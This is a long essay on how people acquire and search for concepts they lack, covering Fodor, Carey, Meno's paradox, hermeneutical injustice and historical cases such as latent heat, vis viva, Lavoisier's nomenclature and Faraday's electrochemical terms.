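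What Alex had learned about 7 was consistent with any number above six. He chose the right one without testing his guess against examples, so learners can sometimes arrive at a meaning without step 1 of Fodor's argument. The concept may not have been new in Fodor's sense, because "one more than six" could be a combination of ideas Alex already had, although Carey thinks he reached it by lining up two ordered series. This evidence also comes from a single, very unusual bird.

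Rey also distinguished between possessing a concept and being able to use it. On this view, children possess every concept they could eventually use, and bootstrapping only makes some of them available. Carey replies that this makes the claim empty, since nobody denies that a baby can grow up to think about quarks. Carey is right, at least if we want to know what people can think and ask, because someone who may acquire a concept in ten years cannot use it to ask a question today.

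### New concepts as combinations of old ones

Another response to Fodor accepts that every new concept is a combination of things the learner already has, but denies that this makes it any less new. "Lift" might mean "cause to go up", for example. In 2012, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model that learns to count in this way. They gave it 15 primitives, including the ideas of a set of one, two, three or four things, the order of the number words, and some general logic. They then showed it sets of objects along with the matching words. After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, it arrived at a rule:

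- If there is one thing, say "one".
- Otherwise, take one thing away, find the word for what is left, and say the next word on the list.

Like children, the model learned "one", "two" and "three" before it found the general rule. A search through combinations can therefore produce what looks like a sudden leap. Carey accepts that children could in principle learn this way but doubts that they do. Nobody has shown that three-year-olds have the logic the researchers gave the model. Children also know about many things besides number, and a search that included all that knowledge would have far too many combinations to try. The meanings of the first few words also do not help the model find the general rule, whereas in Carey's account they are essential.

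Rule and Piantadosi defend a much more general version. Some very simple systems, called Turing-universal, can carry out any computation that any computer can. If human minds are Turing-universal and concepts are computations, people already have the parts for every possible concept, and learning cannot add to what they could in principle express. The parts need not be concepts themselves, just as a letter on a screen consists of bits and not of smaller letters. Nobody can give a good definition of "paint", perhaps because English has no words for the parts of that concept.

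Even if this is right, people can still have conceptual gaps. Someone might have all the parts of a concept but be unable to produce any phrase that expresses it. The argument also depends on concepts being only computations. In Carey's view, what a concept means depends partly on what it refers to in the world, so people might need to meet a kangaroo, or hear about one, before they could have the concept.

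What a mind can express in principle may also be very different from what it can think in practice. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine only five symbols at once, so it cannot think a concept with six parts. But suppose it combines three of the parts and names the result, then does the same with the other three. The six-part concept is now a combination of two symbols. By naming things it could already express, the mind has become able to think something it could not think before. Fodor accepted much the same point in 1975, but set it aside because his argument was about minds with unlimited resources, which no actual person has.

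Rule and Piantadosi also suggest that people can have a concept to a greater or lesser degree. Let $T(c)$ be the number of bits (choices between 0 and 1) that it takes to specify a concept $c$, and let $R(c)$ be the number that a particular learner still has to get from outside. The degree to which the learner has the concept is then

$$T(c) - R(c).$$

They illustrate this with the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify. Someone typing it into an ordinary word processor has to supply almost all of them. If a program instead had 19 unlabelled buttons that each typed out one chapter, the user would only have to press them in the right order, which takes about 57 bits. The program would already contain nearly all the information needed to specify the book.

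By this measure, the English speaker of 1776 almost had the concept of sushi, since a six-word phrase was enough to supply the rest. Caesar was much further from the concept of tungsten. Rule and Piantadosi add that existing concepts can get in the way. For example, everyday ideas about space and time may mean that learning relativity takes more information than stating it. There is no agreed way to count the bits in a real concept, so the measure is more useful for comparing cases than for calculation.

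### When a new word pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how much difference a definable word can make. Suppose the solution to some problem is a string of 30 bits. There are

$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

strings of that length, so the solution has about a billion rivals. At one per second, it would take 34 years to check them all. Now suppose that a new primitive replaces a long stretch of the solution and shortens it to 12 bits. There are only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ strings of that length, which would take 68 minutes.

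Of course, anyone could shorten one solution by giving the whole of it a name, which is why Cao and Yang count the savings across a family of tasks. Let $\mathcal{L}'$ be the old language $\mathcal{L}$ with the new primitive $\pi$ added, and let $L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi)$ be the length of the definition of $\pi$. With $L^B$ again for the shortest solution within the search budget, their condition of *amortized compression* says that for a family of tasks $F$,

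$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f).$$

The definition and all the new solutions together must be shorter than all the old solutions together. The other condition, *feasibility extension*, is that some tasks in the family that were previously out of reach become feasible.

To continue the example, suppose the definition of $\pi$ takes 20 bits and its name takes 2. Each task has a 30-bit solution in the old language, but 12 bits are enough in the new one because the 2-bit name replaces the 20-bit definition.

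| Number of tasks | Total without $\pi$ | Total with $\pi$, including its definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 bits | 20 + 12 = 32 bits |
| 2 | 60 bits | 20 + 24 = 44 bits |
| 5 | 150 bits | 20 + 60 = 80 bits |

The new primitive reduces the total description length only if there are two or more tasks. Suppose also that the search can only check strings of up to 20 bits, of which there are about two million. It can then find the 12-bit solutions but not the 30-bit ones, so $\pi$ also meets the condition of feasibility extension.

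Cao and Yang's inequality for amortized compression has a problem. In this example, every old solution is out of reach and so counts as infinitely long, which makes the right-hand side infinite. Any primitive that brings all the tasks within reach would then pass, even if its definition were a million bits long. The table therefore uses plain description lengths, meaning the length of the shortest solution whether or not the search could find it. Plain lengths make more sense for amortized compression, with the search budget used only for feasibility extension.

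The two conditions tell us whether a primitive is worth having, but not how anyone would find it. Suppose someone tried every possible 20-bit definition, and with each one tried every 12-bit solution. That would take

$$2^{20} \times 2^{12} = 2^{32}$$

attempts, or about 4.3 billion, which is four times as many as it would take to search for a 30-bit solution directly. Someone who learned the new word from another person would need at most 4,096. So a word can be extremely useful to everyone who receives it and still not be worth inventing for the sake of one problem.

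Learners can avoid much of this effort by starting with easier problems. Cao and Yang mention DreamCoder, a program that solves the tasks it can, then saves fragments that recur in its solutions as named functions for later tasks. Children likewise learn the meanings of "one" to "four" before they work out what the larger number words mean. However, DreamCoder's designers give it a formal language, a set of tasks and a way to check its answers, and inventors of new concepts often have no such check.

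## Can people look for an answer whose concepts they lack?

People looking for a concept that nobody has yet may have no clear idea of what to look for or how to check what they find. Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924) contains a famous argument that such a search is impossible. Plato probably wrote the dialogue about 385 BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*.

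### Meno's paradox

Meno has tried several times to say what virtue is, and Socrates has found fault with every attempt. Socrates admits to having no idea either, and suggests that they look into it together. Meno answers with three questions. How can Socrates look for something when he does not know at all what it is? Which of the things he doesn't know will he choose as the thing to look for? And if he happens to come across it, how will he know that this is it? Socrates turns the questions into an argument:

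1. A person either knows a thing or does not know it.
2. Someone who knows it has no need to look for it.
3. Someone who does not know it cannot look for it, because they do not know what to look for.
4. So nobody can look for anything.

People do find things out, so something must be wrong with this argument. Carpenter and Ganeri (2009), in *Can You Seek The Answer To This Question?*, point out that "know" changes its meaning between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is true only of someone who knows everything about the thing, and step 3 only of someone who knows nothing about it, not even whether it is an object, an event or a quality. Most people who are looking for something know some things about it but not everything.

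In *The Possibility of Inquiry*, the philosopher Gail Fine separates two worries in Meno's questions, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The first is that a person with no grasp of a thing has no target to aim at, and the second is that they would not recognise the thing if they found it. Fine thinks Plato's answer to both is true belief, which can guide a search even when it falls short of knowledge.

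In the dialogue, Socrates tests this on an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of 2 feet, which has an area of 4 square feet, and asks for the side of a square twice as big. The boy suggests 4 feet, which gives an area of 16, and then 3 feet, which gives 9. The right length is

$$\sqrt{8} = 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83 \text{ feet},$$

and no whole number or fraction expresses it exactly. Socrates tells the boy that he can point to the line if he would rather not count. Socrates then draws in some diagonals, and the boy sees that a square built on the diagonal of the original has twice its area. Only at the end does Socrates mention that experts call this line a "diagonal".

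The boy had no number for the answer and no word for the line, but he could still look for it using the description "the side of a square twice as big", which also let him reject 4 and 3. He might never have thought of the diagonal, though, if Socrates had not drawn it.

Descriptions are not always this helpful. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, compares looking for your keys with looking for "my nephew's favourite thing to play with". The second description fits exactly one object, but you could pick that object up and not realise it was the right one. Ebrey thinks Meno's problem is of this kind. Meno and Socrates both have some ideas about virtue, but Socrates says that people who cannot define it do not know "at all" what it is. He also holds that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know a part of it such as justice, before knowing what it is. This rules out the clues that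 people use in other searches. Meno could keep proposing definitions (Ebrey's example is "putting on a hat") and never be able to tell that one of them was right.

If Ebrey is right, pointing out that people have true beliefs is not enough. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews has a similar doubt, because Meno already seems to distinguish knowledge from true belief and is puzzled anyway. However, Socrates' rule looks too strict. People who can't define justice still agree that it is unjust to punish someone known to be innocent, and they can reject any definition that implies otherwise. Shared judgements like this let people test a proposed definition, but don't supply one.

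The same gap appears in an Indian version of the paradox. Carpenter and Ganeri describe how Śabara, a commentator writing around 400 CE, asks how anyone can inquire into moral duty, since people either know what it is or do not. Śabara answers that people already have different ideas of duty, so they can inquire into who is right. This accounts well for many inquiries, but it doesn't help if everybody is wrong.

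### Two ways to be stuck on a question

In papers on explanation and why-questions in the 1960s, the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger described two ways of being stuck on a question. Someone in a *p-predicament* believes that a question has a right answer, but sees a decisive objection to every answer they can think of. Someone in a *b-predicament* faces a question that does have a right answer, but one they can't conceive of or state.

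Suppose a physicist in the 1860s wonders how the Sun keeps shining. Perhaps it burns, like coal. The Sun has a mass of about $2\times10^{30}$ kilograms and gives off about $3.8\times10^{26}$ joules a second, while a kilogram of coal yields about $3\times10^{7}$ joules. A Sun made of coal would therefore last

$$\frac{(2\times10^{30})\times(3\times10^{7})}{3.8\times10^{26}} \approx 1.6\times10^{11} \text{ seconds},$$

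or about 5,000 years. Perhaps the Sun is slowly shrinking under its own weight and heating up as it does so. That would keep it going for some tens of millions of years, but many geologists thought that the Earth's rocks had taken hundreds of millions of years to form. A physicist who believed the geologists had a decisive objection to both answers, and so was in a p-predicament.

The same physicist was also in a b-predicament. The Sun shines because hydrogen nuclei in its core fuse into helium, and nobody in the 1860s had the concept of an atomic nucleus.

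People can be in either predicament without the other. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought that the geologists were wrong and that shrinking explained the Sun's heat. He was happy with this answer, so he was not in a p-predicament, but the right answer was as far beyond him as it was beyond anyone else. By 1920 Arthur Eddington could suggest that the Sun turns hydrogen into helium. Some physicists objected that the core was not hot enough. Anyone who found this objection and the older ones decisive was in a p-predicament, even though they could state the right answer.

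You can work out that you are in a p-predicament by going through the answers you can think of. It is much harder to know that you are in a b-predicament, because even if all those answers are wrong, the right one may need a concept you lack or may just not have occurred to you yet.

The example also shows that people can look for an answer they can't conceive. Anyone could ask "How does the Sun keep shining?" because it contains only everyday concepts. People could even say some of what a good answer would have to do, such as account for enough heat over a long enough time. Because a question and its answer can need different concepts, Fodor's puzzle about how anyone could learn a concept without already having it doesn't rule out looking for the answer.

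### Trouble before questions

Meno and the physicist both start with a question. The American philosopher John Dewey, in *Logic* (1938), thought that inquiry usually starts earlier, in what he called an indeterminate situation, where things are unsettled or do not fit together and it isn't clear what to do. According to a University of Houston course summary of the book, the situation itself is doubtful, so the doubt is not just "in us". Someone who worries when nothing is wrong does not have a problem to solve in Dewey's sense.

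People then have to work out what the problem is, which Dewey called the "institution of a problem". They observe what is fixed in the situation, and those facts suggest possible solutions. They reason about what would follow from each suggestion, then act on one and see whether it works. In one of Dewey's examples, a fire alarm sounds in a crowded hall. The aisles and exits are in known places, the fire is somewhere, and the crowd may or may not stay calm. These facts suggest a way out, and people try it. The inquiry ends when the situation is settled.

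Dewey called this theory of inquiry "logic", and Brown, in *John Dewey's Logic of Science*, considers it the core of Dewey's philosophy of science. It offers a practical answer to Meno. People in trouble can aim to end it, and they can often recognise success because the trouble stops. In Ebrey's example, a parent with a crying baby does not know what will help, but knows what a calm baby is like, and can try milk, then a blanket, then a walk.

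Dewey also thought that the way people state a problem decides which facts they look for and which suggestions they take seriously. A clear question about the wrong thing can therefore be worse than a vague one. The flatmates who keep quarrelling could settle on "Who left these dishes?", which is clear and has a true answer, but answering it won't stop the resentment from coming back next week.

The end of the trouble is not a very reliable test, though. The baby may have been about to fall asleep anyway, and the flatmates would stop quarrelling if one of them moved out. Dewey defined inquiry as turning an unsettled situation into a unified whole, and Bertrand Russell complained that this would also cover a sergeant drilling recruits. Dewey could reply that he meant only changes that people bring about by observing and reasoning, but even then they may have found a comfortable answer rather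 than the right one. Dewey's account also explains little about Kelvin, who was missing the right answer and did not notice any trouble.

### Answers that nobody thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists are often in Kelvin's position. They frequently accept a theory by ruling out every other explanation they can think of, which works only if the true explanation is among the ones they considered. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised a version of this worry earlier: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou 2022, a seminar handout on Stanford's book).

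Stanford's own argument is historical. As Votsis summarises it in a review, scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported roughly as well as the theories they held. Later scientists thought of some of these alternatives and accepted them. Stanford concludes that today's theories probably have such alternatives too, at least the theories about things nobody can observe directly.

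One of the main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, published in 1868. Darwin suggested that every part of a parent's body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into similar parts in the child. In this theory, the parent's nose helps cause the child's nose. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that the two noses might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, although nothing Darwin knew ruled this out.

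Stanford directs the argument against scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. Realists had already faced the pessimistic induction, the argument that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. Chakravartty (2007) accepts that Stanford's argument is new, but thinks that a good enough reply to the pessimistic induction would answer both. The reply is that realists need to believe only the parts of a theory that explain why it works. For example, physicists gave up the idea that light is a wave in an invisible substance called the ether, but they kept the equations for how much light a glass surface reflects.

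Stanford answers that people can pick out the right parts only once they know which ones survived. This seems to be a real problem for realists who want to know what to believe now. But Stanford's conclusion relies heavily on a few nineteenth-century theories of heredity, and it is hard to know how typical those are. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* argues that even people who doubt realism because of the history of science have reasons not to adopt Stanford's framework.

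Darwin's case is informative whether or not realism is true. Darwin could ask how parents pass on their features, and he had an answer, so he had no particular reason to keep looking. This doesn't show that he was unable to think of the alternative. His cousin Francis Galton proposed a theory of that kind within a few years, using much the same evidence. When Galton sent it to him, Darwin replied that very few readers would be able to work out what it meant. The idea was evidently hard, but not impossible, for people of the time to grasp.

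### Harm without a public name

Missing concepts can also make it hard for people to say what someone is doing to them. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University for eight years. She left after a professor repeatedly made unwanted sexual advances and she asked for a transfer but didn't get one. When she applied for unemployment benefits, a claims investigator asked why she had left. She "was at a loss", according to Susan Brownmiller's account, which Willis quotes. She put down "personal reasons", and her claim failed.

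In 1975 Wood met a group of women who turned out to have had similar experiences at work. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for the behaviour. They tried "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but wanted a term that covered everything from remarks to assault, and somebody then suggested "sexual harassment".

According to the philosopher Miranda Fricker, Wood suffered a second wrong when she could not explain the harassment, which Fricker calls *hermeneutical injustice*. Prejudice keeps some groups from having much say in how a society describes experience, so the society lacks shared concepts that those groups need. *Speak No Evil* explains that, in Fricker's view, this lack may leave people unable to make a harmful experience intelligible "to themselves or others". The professor also lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but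 this did him no harm and, if anything, suited him.

Critics, including Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson, think that this underestimates the people who suffer. Members of a mistreated group may understand their situation quite well and have ways of talking about it among themselves, while everyone else fails or refuses to listen. Wood's story supports these critics. She knew enough to ask for a transfer. The other women recognised what had happened to her before anyone had a name for it, and they could not have rejected three names as not quite right without a fairly good idea of what they wanted to name. By then, at least, they had only a lexical gap. How well Wood understood her experience before she met them is less clear, because her inability to explain it to an official doesn't show that she couldn't understand it.

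Fricker's account can accommodate much of this. In a later version, which *Speak No Evil* cites, the gap is in the set of concepts that almost anyone can use and expect almost anyone else to understand. A concept can be missing from that set even if every woman in an office has it. On this account, Wood's trouble was that the investigator lacked the concept and the form had no place for it.

Another of Fricker's examples fits the original account better. In the late 1960s Wendy Sanford went to a women's discussion group and heard about postnatal depression for the first time. She and her husband had both been blaming her, but within 45 minutes she saw that her condition "wasn't my personal deficiency". Sanford had misunderstood her own experience, although other people already had the concept.

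Sanford could describe her trouble as failing as a mother and a wife, and anyone who heard about the professor's behaviour could call it flirting. In both cases people could apply a familiar idea to the experience, but it was the wrong one. People who lack a concept can sometimes still describe their experience, and they may be worse off with the wrong description than with none.

### Questions asked badly and questions nobody can ask

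Sanford could have asked "What is wrong with me?" at any time. It was a bad question because it presupposed that the fault was hers. But it was about the right thing, and a doctor who knew about postnatal depression could have answered it usefully. People can also ask "What is virtue?" and "How does the Sun keep shining?" without the concepts they need for an answer. To ask a question badly, a person needs only a description that leads toward the answer and excludes a few wrong ones.

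Other questions can't be asked yet because the missing concept is part of the question. In 1850 nobody could ask how fast the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, because nobody had heard of helium or could have described the process in other words. Physicists reached that question by starting with a worse one, how the Sun keeps shining. They rejected one answer after another, borrowed ideas from work on radioactivity and the atom, and eventually could ask about the rate.

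This depends on people staying dissatisfied with the answers they have. Caesar could have asked what his sword was made of, which is a bad way of asking about tungsten but leads in that direction. A smith would have said "iron", and Caesar would have had no reason to ask again. Similarly, Kelvin, Darwin and Sanford each already had an answer to a rough version of the right question. Already having an answer may be a more common obstacle than being unable to ask anything at all. It is hard to be sure, since we know about these cases only because somebody eventually found the missing concept, and any difficulties that nobody has managed to ask about, even badly, would have left no record.

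## What do cases from the history of science show?

Historians can trace how some concepts in physics and chemistry formed because the letters, lecture notes and published experiments survive. They can compare the questions people asked before and after a concept formed, and see whether the word or the idea came first.

Historians and philosophers of science disagree about how deeply scientific concepts have changed. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists sometimes replace a whole framework, dropping old questions and taking up new ones. Arabatzis and Kindi describe the boldest version of this view, which Kuhn shared with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *The Problem of Conceptual Change in the Philosophy and History of Science*. In this version, an old concept and its successor refer to completely different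 things, so the subject that scientists study changes too. Opponents of this view think scientists mostly keep their concepts and learn more about the same things.

### Heat and temperature

The Accademia del Cimento, which met in Florence from 1657 to 1667, was the first group to study heat systematically. Its members, who called themselves the Experimenters, used thermometers with numbered scales. According to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*, the thermometer they preferred for measuring the weather had 50 degrees. It read 13.5 in melting ice and usually reached about 40 in the summer sun.

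Physicists now distinguish how hot something is, its temperature, from the amount of heat needed to make it that hot. Two cups of tea at 80 °C are no hotter than one, but they took twice as much heat to warm. Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey found in a 1983 study that the Experimenters had a single concept, "degree of heat", which sometimes referred to what we call temperature and sometimes to an amount of heat (summarised in Carey, 1988, *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*).

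Using one word for two things does not prove that someone has only one concept. Carey argues that the Experimenters' heat had both an intensity, like temperature, and a strength with which it acted on things, like an amount of heat. They never measured the two separately or asked how they were related. Carey therefore argues against the view that they had no idea of an amount of heat, and also against the view that they had both ideas and believed that the two always rise together.

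John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, found this puzzling. In a letter to Carey, McCarthy (1983) pointed out that everyone knows a little cold water barely cools a lot of hot water. Making sense of this seems to require one quantity that adds up and another that does not. "How then did they manage to remain confused?" he asked. He wanted to know because he believed that all concepts outside mathematics are somewhat confused, so an intelligent program would have to be able to use confused concepts and correct them later.

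Perhaps a single concept works well enough as long as nobody calculates. If heat includes a power to act on things, a large pot of hot water acts more strongly than a small cup of cold. A less flattering explanation is also possible. In *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento*, Boschiero uses unpublished letters to argue that the academicians only built experiments that they could interpret in favour of their own philosophies of nature. If so, they may have failed to ask some questions more because of what they wanted to prove than because of which concepts they had.

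Better evidence that the missing distinction held people back comes from the following century. Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit mixed mercury and water at different temperatures for the Dutch chemist Herman Boerhaave, who reported the results in a textbook of 1732. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black later explained them with round numbers. Equal volumes of water at 100 and 150 degrees Fahrenheit settle at 125 when mixed. If the hotter liquid is mercury, the mixture settles at only 120. (Modern values would put it nearer 116.) The mercury cools by 30 degrees and the water warms by only 20, although the water gains exactly the heat that the mercury loses. Warming mercury by one degree therefore takes less heat than warming the same volume of water by one degree.

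Boerhaave concluded instead that heat spreads evenly through space, so that equal volumes at the same temperature contain equal amounts of it. But then the mercury and water would have settled at 125. The physicist Pieter van Musschenbroek agreed with him anyway. Both were ahead of the Experimenters because they could talk about the quantity of heat in a cubic foot of gold or feathers, but they still believed that a thermometer measured that quantity.

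*After chemistry and electricity, heat* dates Black's discovery to 1760, nearly 30 years after Boerhaave's book. This is about the best historical evidence there is for the dependence claim, since Boerhaave was an able chemist and had the right data. After the discovery, Black could ask how much heat it takes to warm a given weight of a substance by one degree. In the Experimenters' terms, the question would be "How much heat gives one degree of heat?", which sounds like a question about the definition of a unit.

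Black had already started to doubt the usual view that ice at its melting point needs only a little more heat to turn entirely into water. He pointed out that a thaw would then melt the winter's snow within minutes and cause terrible floods. Snow actually takes weeks to melt, and all that time it draws heat from its surroundings, but a thermometer in the meltwater shows no rise.

Suppose someone puts 1 kg of ice at 0 °C into 1 kg of water at 80 °C. If the ice were water at 0 °C, the mixture would settle at 40 °C. Instead, it ends up as 2 kg of water at about 0 °C. It takes 4.19 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, so in cooling to 0 °C the hot water gives up

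$$1 \times 4.19 \times 80 \approx 335 \text{ kilojoules}.$$

Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334 kilojoules, almost all the heat that a kilogram of water gives up in cooling from 80 °C to 0 °C. Black mixed equal weights of ice and water at 176 °F (80 °C), and the ice melted, leaving water near freezing. Someone with a single concept of heat can describe this result, but to them 80 degrees of heat seem to have disappeared. Black could say that the heat was still there but no longer showed on the thermometer, so he called it "latent", or hidden.

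In this case the words came late or changed their meaning. The term "latent heat" came into use after the experiments. "Temperature" was an old word for a mixture or balance. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, gives 1626 as its first known use in roughly the modern sense. In the 1750s and 1760s an American newspaper still reported that the liquid in the thermometer had risen, and it did not write about the temperature until the 1780s.

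The thermometer came before both the word and the concept of temperature. Norsen argues that people built the first thermometers to record how warm things feel, and then found that the readings and the feelings disagreed. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used one to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder. Puzzles like this led people to the idea of temperature as a property separate from felt warmth. But having numbers was not enough. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement (2011)* argues that only Black's work allowed people to distinguish a thermometer, which measures how much hotter one thing is than another, from a thermoscope, which shows only that it is hotter.

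### Two measures of force

In 1686 the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz started a dispute about the "force" of a moving body. The followers of René Descartes measured it by multiplying the body's size by its speed. Leibniz multiplied the size by the square of the speed, and later called the result *vis viva*, or "living force". In modern terms, the argument was roughly about momentum and kinetic energy, which come apart in simple cases:

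| | 1 kg at 2 m/s | 2 kg at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, $mv$ | 2 kg m/s | 2 kg m/s |
| Vis viva, $mv^2$ | 4 kg m²/s² | 2 kg m²/s² |
| Kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ | 2 joules | 1 joule |
| Time for a force of 1 newton to stop it | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Distance it travels while stopping | 2 metres | 1 metre |

The two objects have the same force if we measure it by how long they take to stop, but the lighter one has twice as much if we measure it by how far they travel before stopping. The question "What is the true measure of force?" assumes that there is only one.

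Leibniz's own argument was about falling weights. Lifting 1 pound by 4 feet takes as much effort as lifting 4 pounds by 1 foot, so he thought the two weights must gain the same force when they fall back down. Galileo had shown that something falling four times as far reaches twice the speed. Size times speed therefore gives $1 \times 2 = 2$ for the light weight and $4 \times 1 = 4$ for the heavy one, while size times speed squared gives 4 for both.

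The dispute over which quantity should be called "force" went on for decades, even though physicists could calculate both quantities 17 years before Leibniz's paper. In 1669 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens published a paper on collisions between hard bodies. It stated that the total of size times speed squared stays the same, and that the total of size times speed also stays the same if motion in opposite directions counts with opposite signs, which Descartes had not allowed for.

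The Victorian polymath William Whewell considered this a dispute about definitions. In his history of science he wrote that by the 1720s the two sides "all agreed as to the results in each particular case". Jean le Rond d'Alembert, a French mathematician who had taken part in the dispute, said much the same in 1758, and added that one measure describes a force acting over time and the other a force acting over distance.

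This is mostly right, but it leaves out a question that only one side had a reason to ask. Suppose two 1 kg lumps of clay, each moving at 1 m/s, collide head-on and stop. Their total momentum is zero both before and after the collision, because they were moving in opposite directions, but their vis viva falls from 2 to 0. Someone who thinks that only momentum matters has nothing to explain. Leibniz thought that vis viva could not be lost, so he had to explain where it had gone. He suggested that it had passed into the invisible motion of the clay's tiny parts. The clay does warm up, but only by about a two-thousandth of a degree, which nobody at the time could have measured. In the 1840s James Joule and others showed that heat and motion can turn into each other at a fixed rate.

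The modern words came long after the quantities. Thomas Young proposed calling $mv^2$ "energy" in 1807, and "kinetic energy" followed around the middle of the century. Until then, people had used the old word "force", which encouraged them to look for one answer when there were two.

### Lavoisier's names

In the 1780s chemists used names that gave little indication of what substances were made of. "Oil of vitriol" was an acid, "butter of antimony" contained no butter, and "Glauber's salt" was named after the man who had described it. In 1787 Antoine Lavoisier and three other French chemists published a new system in which compounds were named after their components. Sulphur forms two acids, and the one with more oxygen became sulphuric acid and the other sulphurous acid. Their salts became sulphates and sulphites. Someone who had never seen Glauber's salt could now work out from its new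 name, sulphate of soda, how to make it.

Lavoisier gave much of the credit to the philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, who taught that a well-made language is a method of analysis. In the preface to his 1789 textbook, Lavoisier quotes Condillac as saying that "we think only through the medium of words". He adds that he had set out only to improve the names, but that the work turned into a treatise on chemistry and he could not prevent it. He thought nobody could improve the language of a science without improving the science, or the other way round.

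It is less clear that the language came first. In 1772 Lavoisier found that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and by the late 1770s he was explaining burning as combination with part of the air. The idea that became "oxygen" was therefore about ten years older than the system of names. The system did not depend on the idea either, since Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, one of Lavoisier's three co-authors, had proposed systematic names in 1782, when he still accepted the older theory of burning that Lavoisier was attacking. Condillac gave Lavoisier a good account of why the names mattered, but probably did not lead him to the discoveries.

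Once the system existed, though, it led chemists to questions. Lavoisier believed that every acid consists of oxygen (the name means "acid-former") and something else. Nobody had extracted this other component from muriatic, fluoric or boracic acid, but he still listed a "muriatic radical", a "fluoric radical" and a "boracic radical" among the simple substances. These names were placeholders for substances that chemists could now try to isolate.

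They succeeded with boracic acid in 1808, when chemists in London and Paris obtained boron. With muriatic acid, the name misled them. This is hydrochloric acid, which contains hydrogen and chlorine but no oxygen. Chemists already knew chlorine as a greenish gas, but they called it "oxygenated muriatic acid" and assumed it contained even more oxygen than the ordinary acid. In 1810 Humphry Davy reported that he had heated charcoal white-hot in the gas and could get no oxygen from it. He concluded it was an element, and named it after its colour so that the name would not depend on a theory.

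Some chemists saw this danger from the start. Henry Cavendish complained in 1787 that nothing fixes a theory in learners' minds better than basing all the names they use on it. He had a point, but the same names also made the theory easy to test, because they were based on exactly what each substance was supposed to contain.

### Faraday asks for neutral words

Michael Faraday, who had started out as Davy's assistant, was studying how an electric current splits a liquid into its components. Chemists called the two metal plates in the liquid "poles", and many thought each plate attracted one of the components, as a magnet attracts iron. Anyone who thinks this would naturally ask how the pull weakens with distance. Faraday doubted this pull existed. In 1833 he had decomposed a salt solution with only air where the metal plate would normally be. He thought the plates were "only the doors or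 ways by which the electric current passes".

In April 1834 Faraday wrote to Whewell, who was good at Greek and had recently coined the word "scientist". Faraday wanted names for his facts "without involving more theory than I could help". His friend Whitlock Nicholl, a physician, had already helped him with "electrode" and "electrolyte", but he still needed names for the two electrodes. He was considering "eisode" and "exode", the ways in and out. These names assumed that something flows in a particular direction, and physicists might later change their minds about that.

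Whewell recommended "anode" and "cathode", from the Greek for a way up and a way down. The names are based on an imagined electric current that causes the Earth's magnetism and circles the planet from east to west, as the sun appears to. If the liquid is lined up so that its own current runs the same way, the anode is on the side where the sun rises and the cathode is on the side where it sets. Because the names refer to position, they would still pick out the same electrodes if physicists changed their minds about what was flowing, or which way. This is more or less what happened when electrons turned out to move in the opposite direction to the conventional current.

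In a letter in May, Whewell also suggested "anion" and "cation" for the components that go to the anode and the cathode, and "ion", meaning "going", for both. Faraday reported that people in London had objected strongly to the new terms until he mentioned that they were Whewell's. Whewell later published rules for coining scientific words.

Faraday made his discovery before he had the new terms. He had written most of his paper by January and added them before it was published. They made it easier to state his finding that the amount of each component released depends only on how much electricity passes. For example, the electricity that releases 1 gram of hydrogen from water also releases 8 grams of oxygen, whatever the size or spacing of the electrodes. People could also use the terms to ask what carries the electricity and how much each particle carries.

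None of these words is completely free of theory. Calling something an "ion", for example, implies that it travels. But Faraday used the word only for whatever turns up at an electrode. In the 1880s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius argued that salts split into charged particles as soon as they dissolve, even without a current. He could call these particles ions by changing only one part of Faraday's definition, the need for a current. By contrast, chemists who used the term "muriatic radical" were predicting what they would find, and they had to drop it when they found something else.

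### Phlogiston and caloric

According to the older theory of burning, anything that can burn contains a substance called phlogiston and releases it in the flame. Metals also contain it, and lose it when they rust or when roasting turns them to powder. The theory explained a good deal. A candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can hold only so much phlogiston. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so it must be nearly all phlogiston. Heating a powdered ore with charcoal turns the ore into metal because phlogiston passes into it from the charcoal.

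The substance that metals were thought to lose when they turn into powder does not exist. When 100 grams of tin turns completely into powder, the powder weighs about 127 grams, because the tin has combined with oxygen from the air. Asking what the metal loses was a mistake, much as blaming cholera on "bad air" was.

The word "phlogiston" still helped chemists classify things correctly. Phlogiston theorists had already grouped burning, rusting and breathing, which look very different but all involve combination with oxygen. In 1774 Joseph Priestley used the theory to make sense of a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He called the gas, which Lavoisier later named oxygen, "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with plenty of room for phlogiston.

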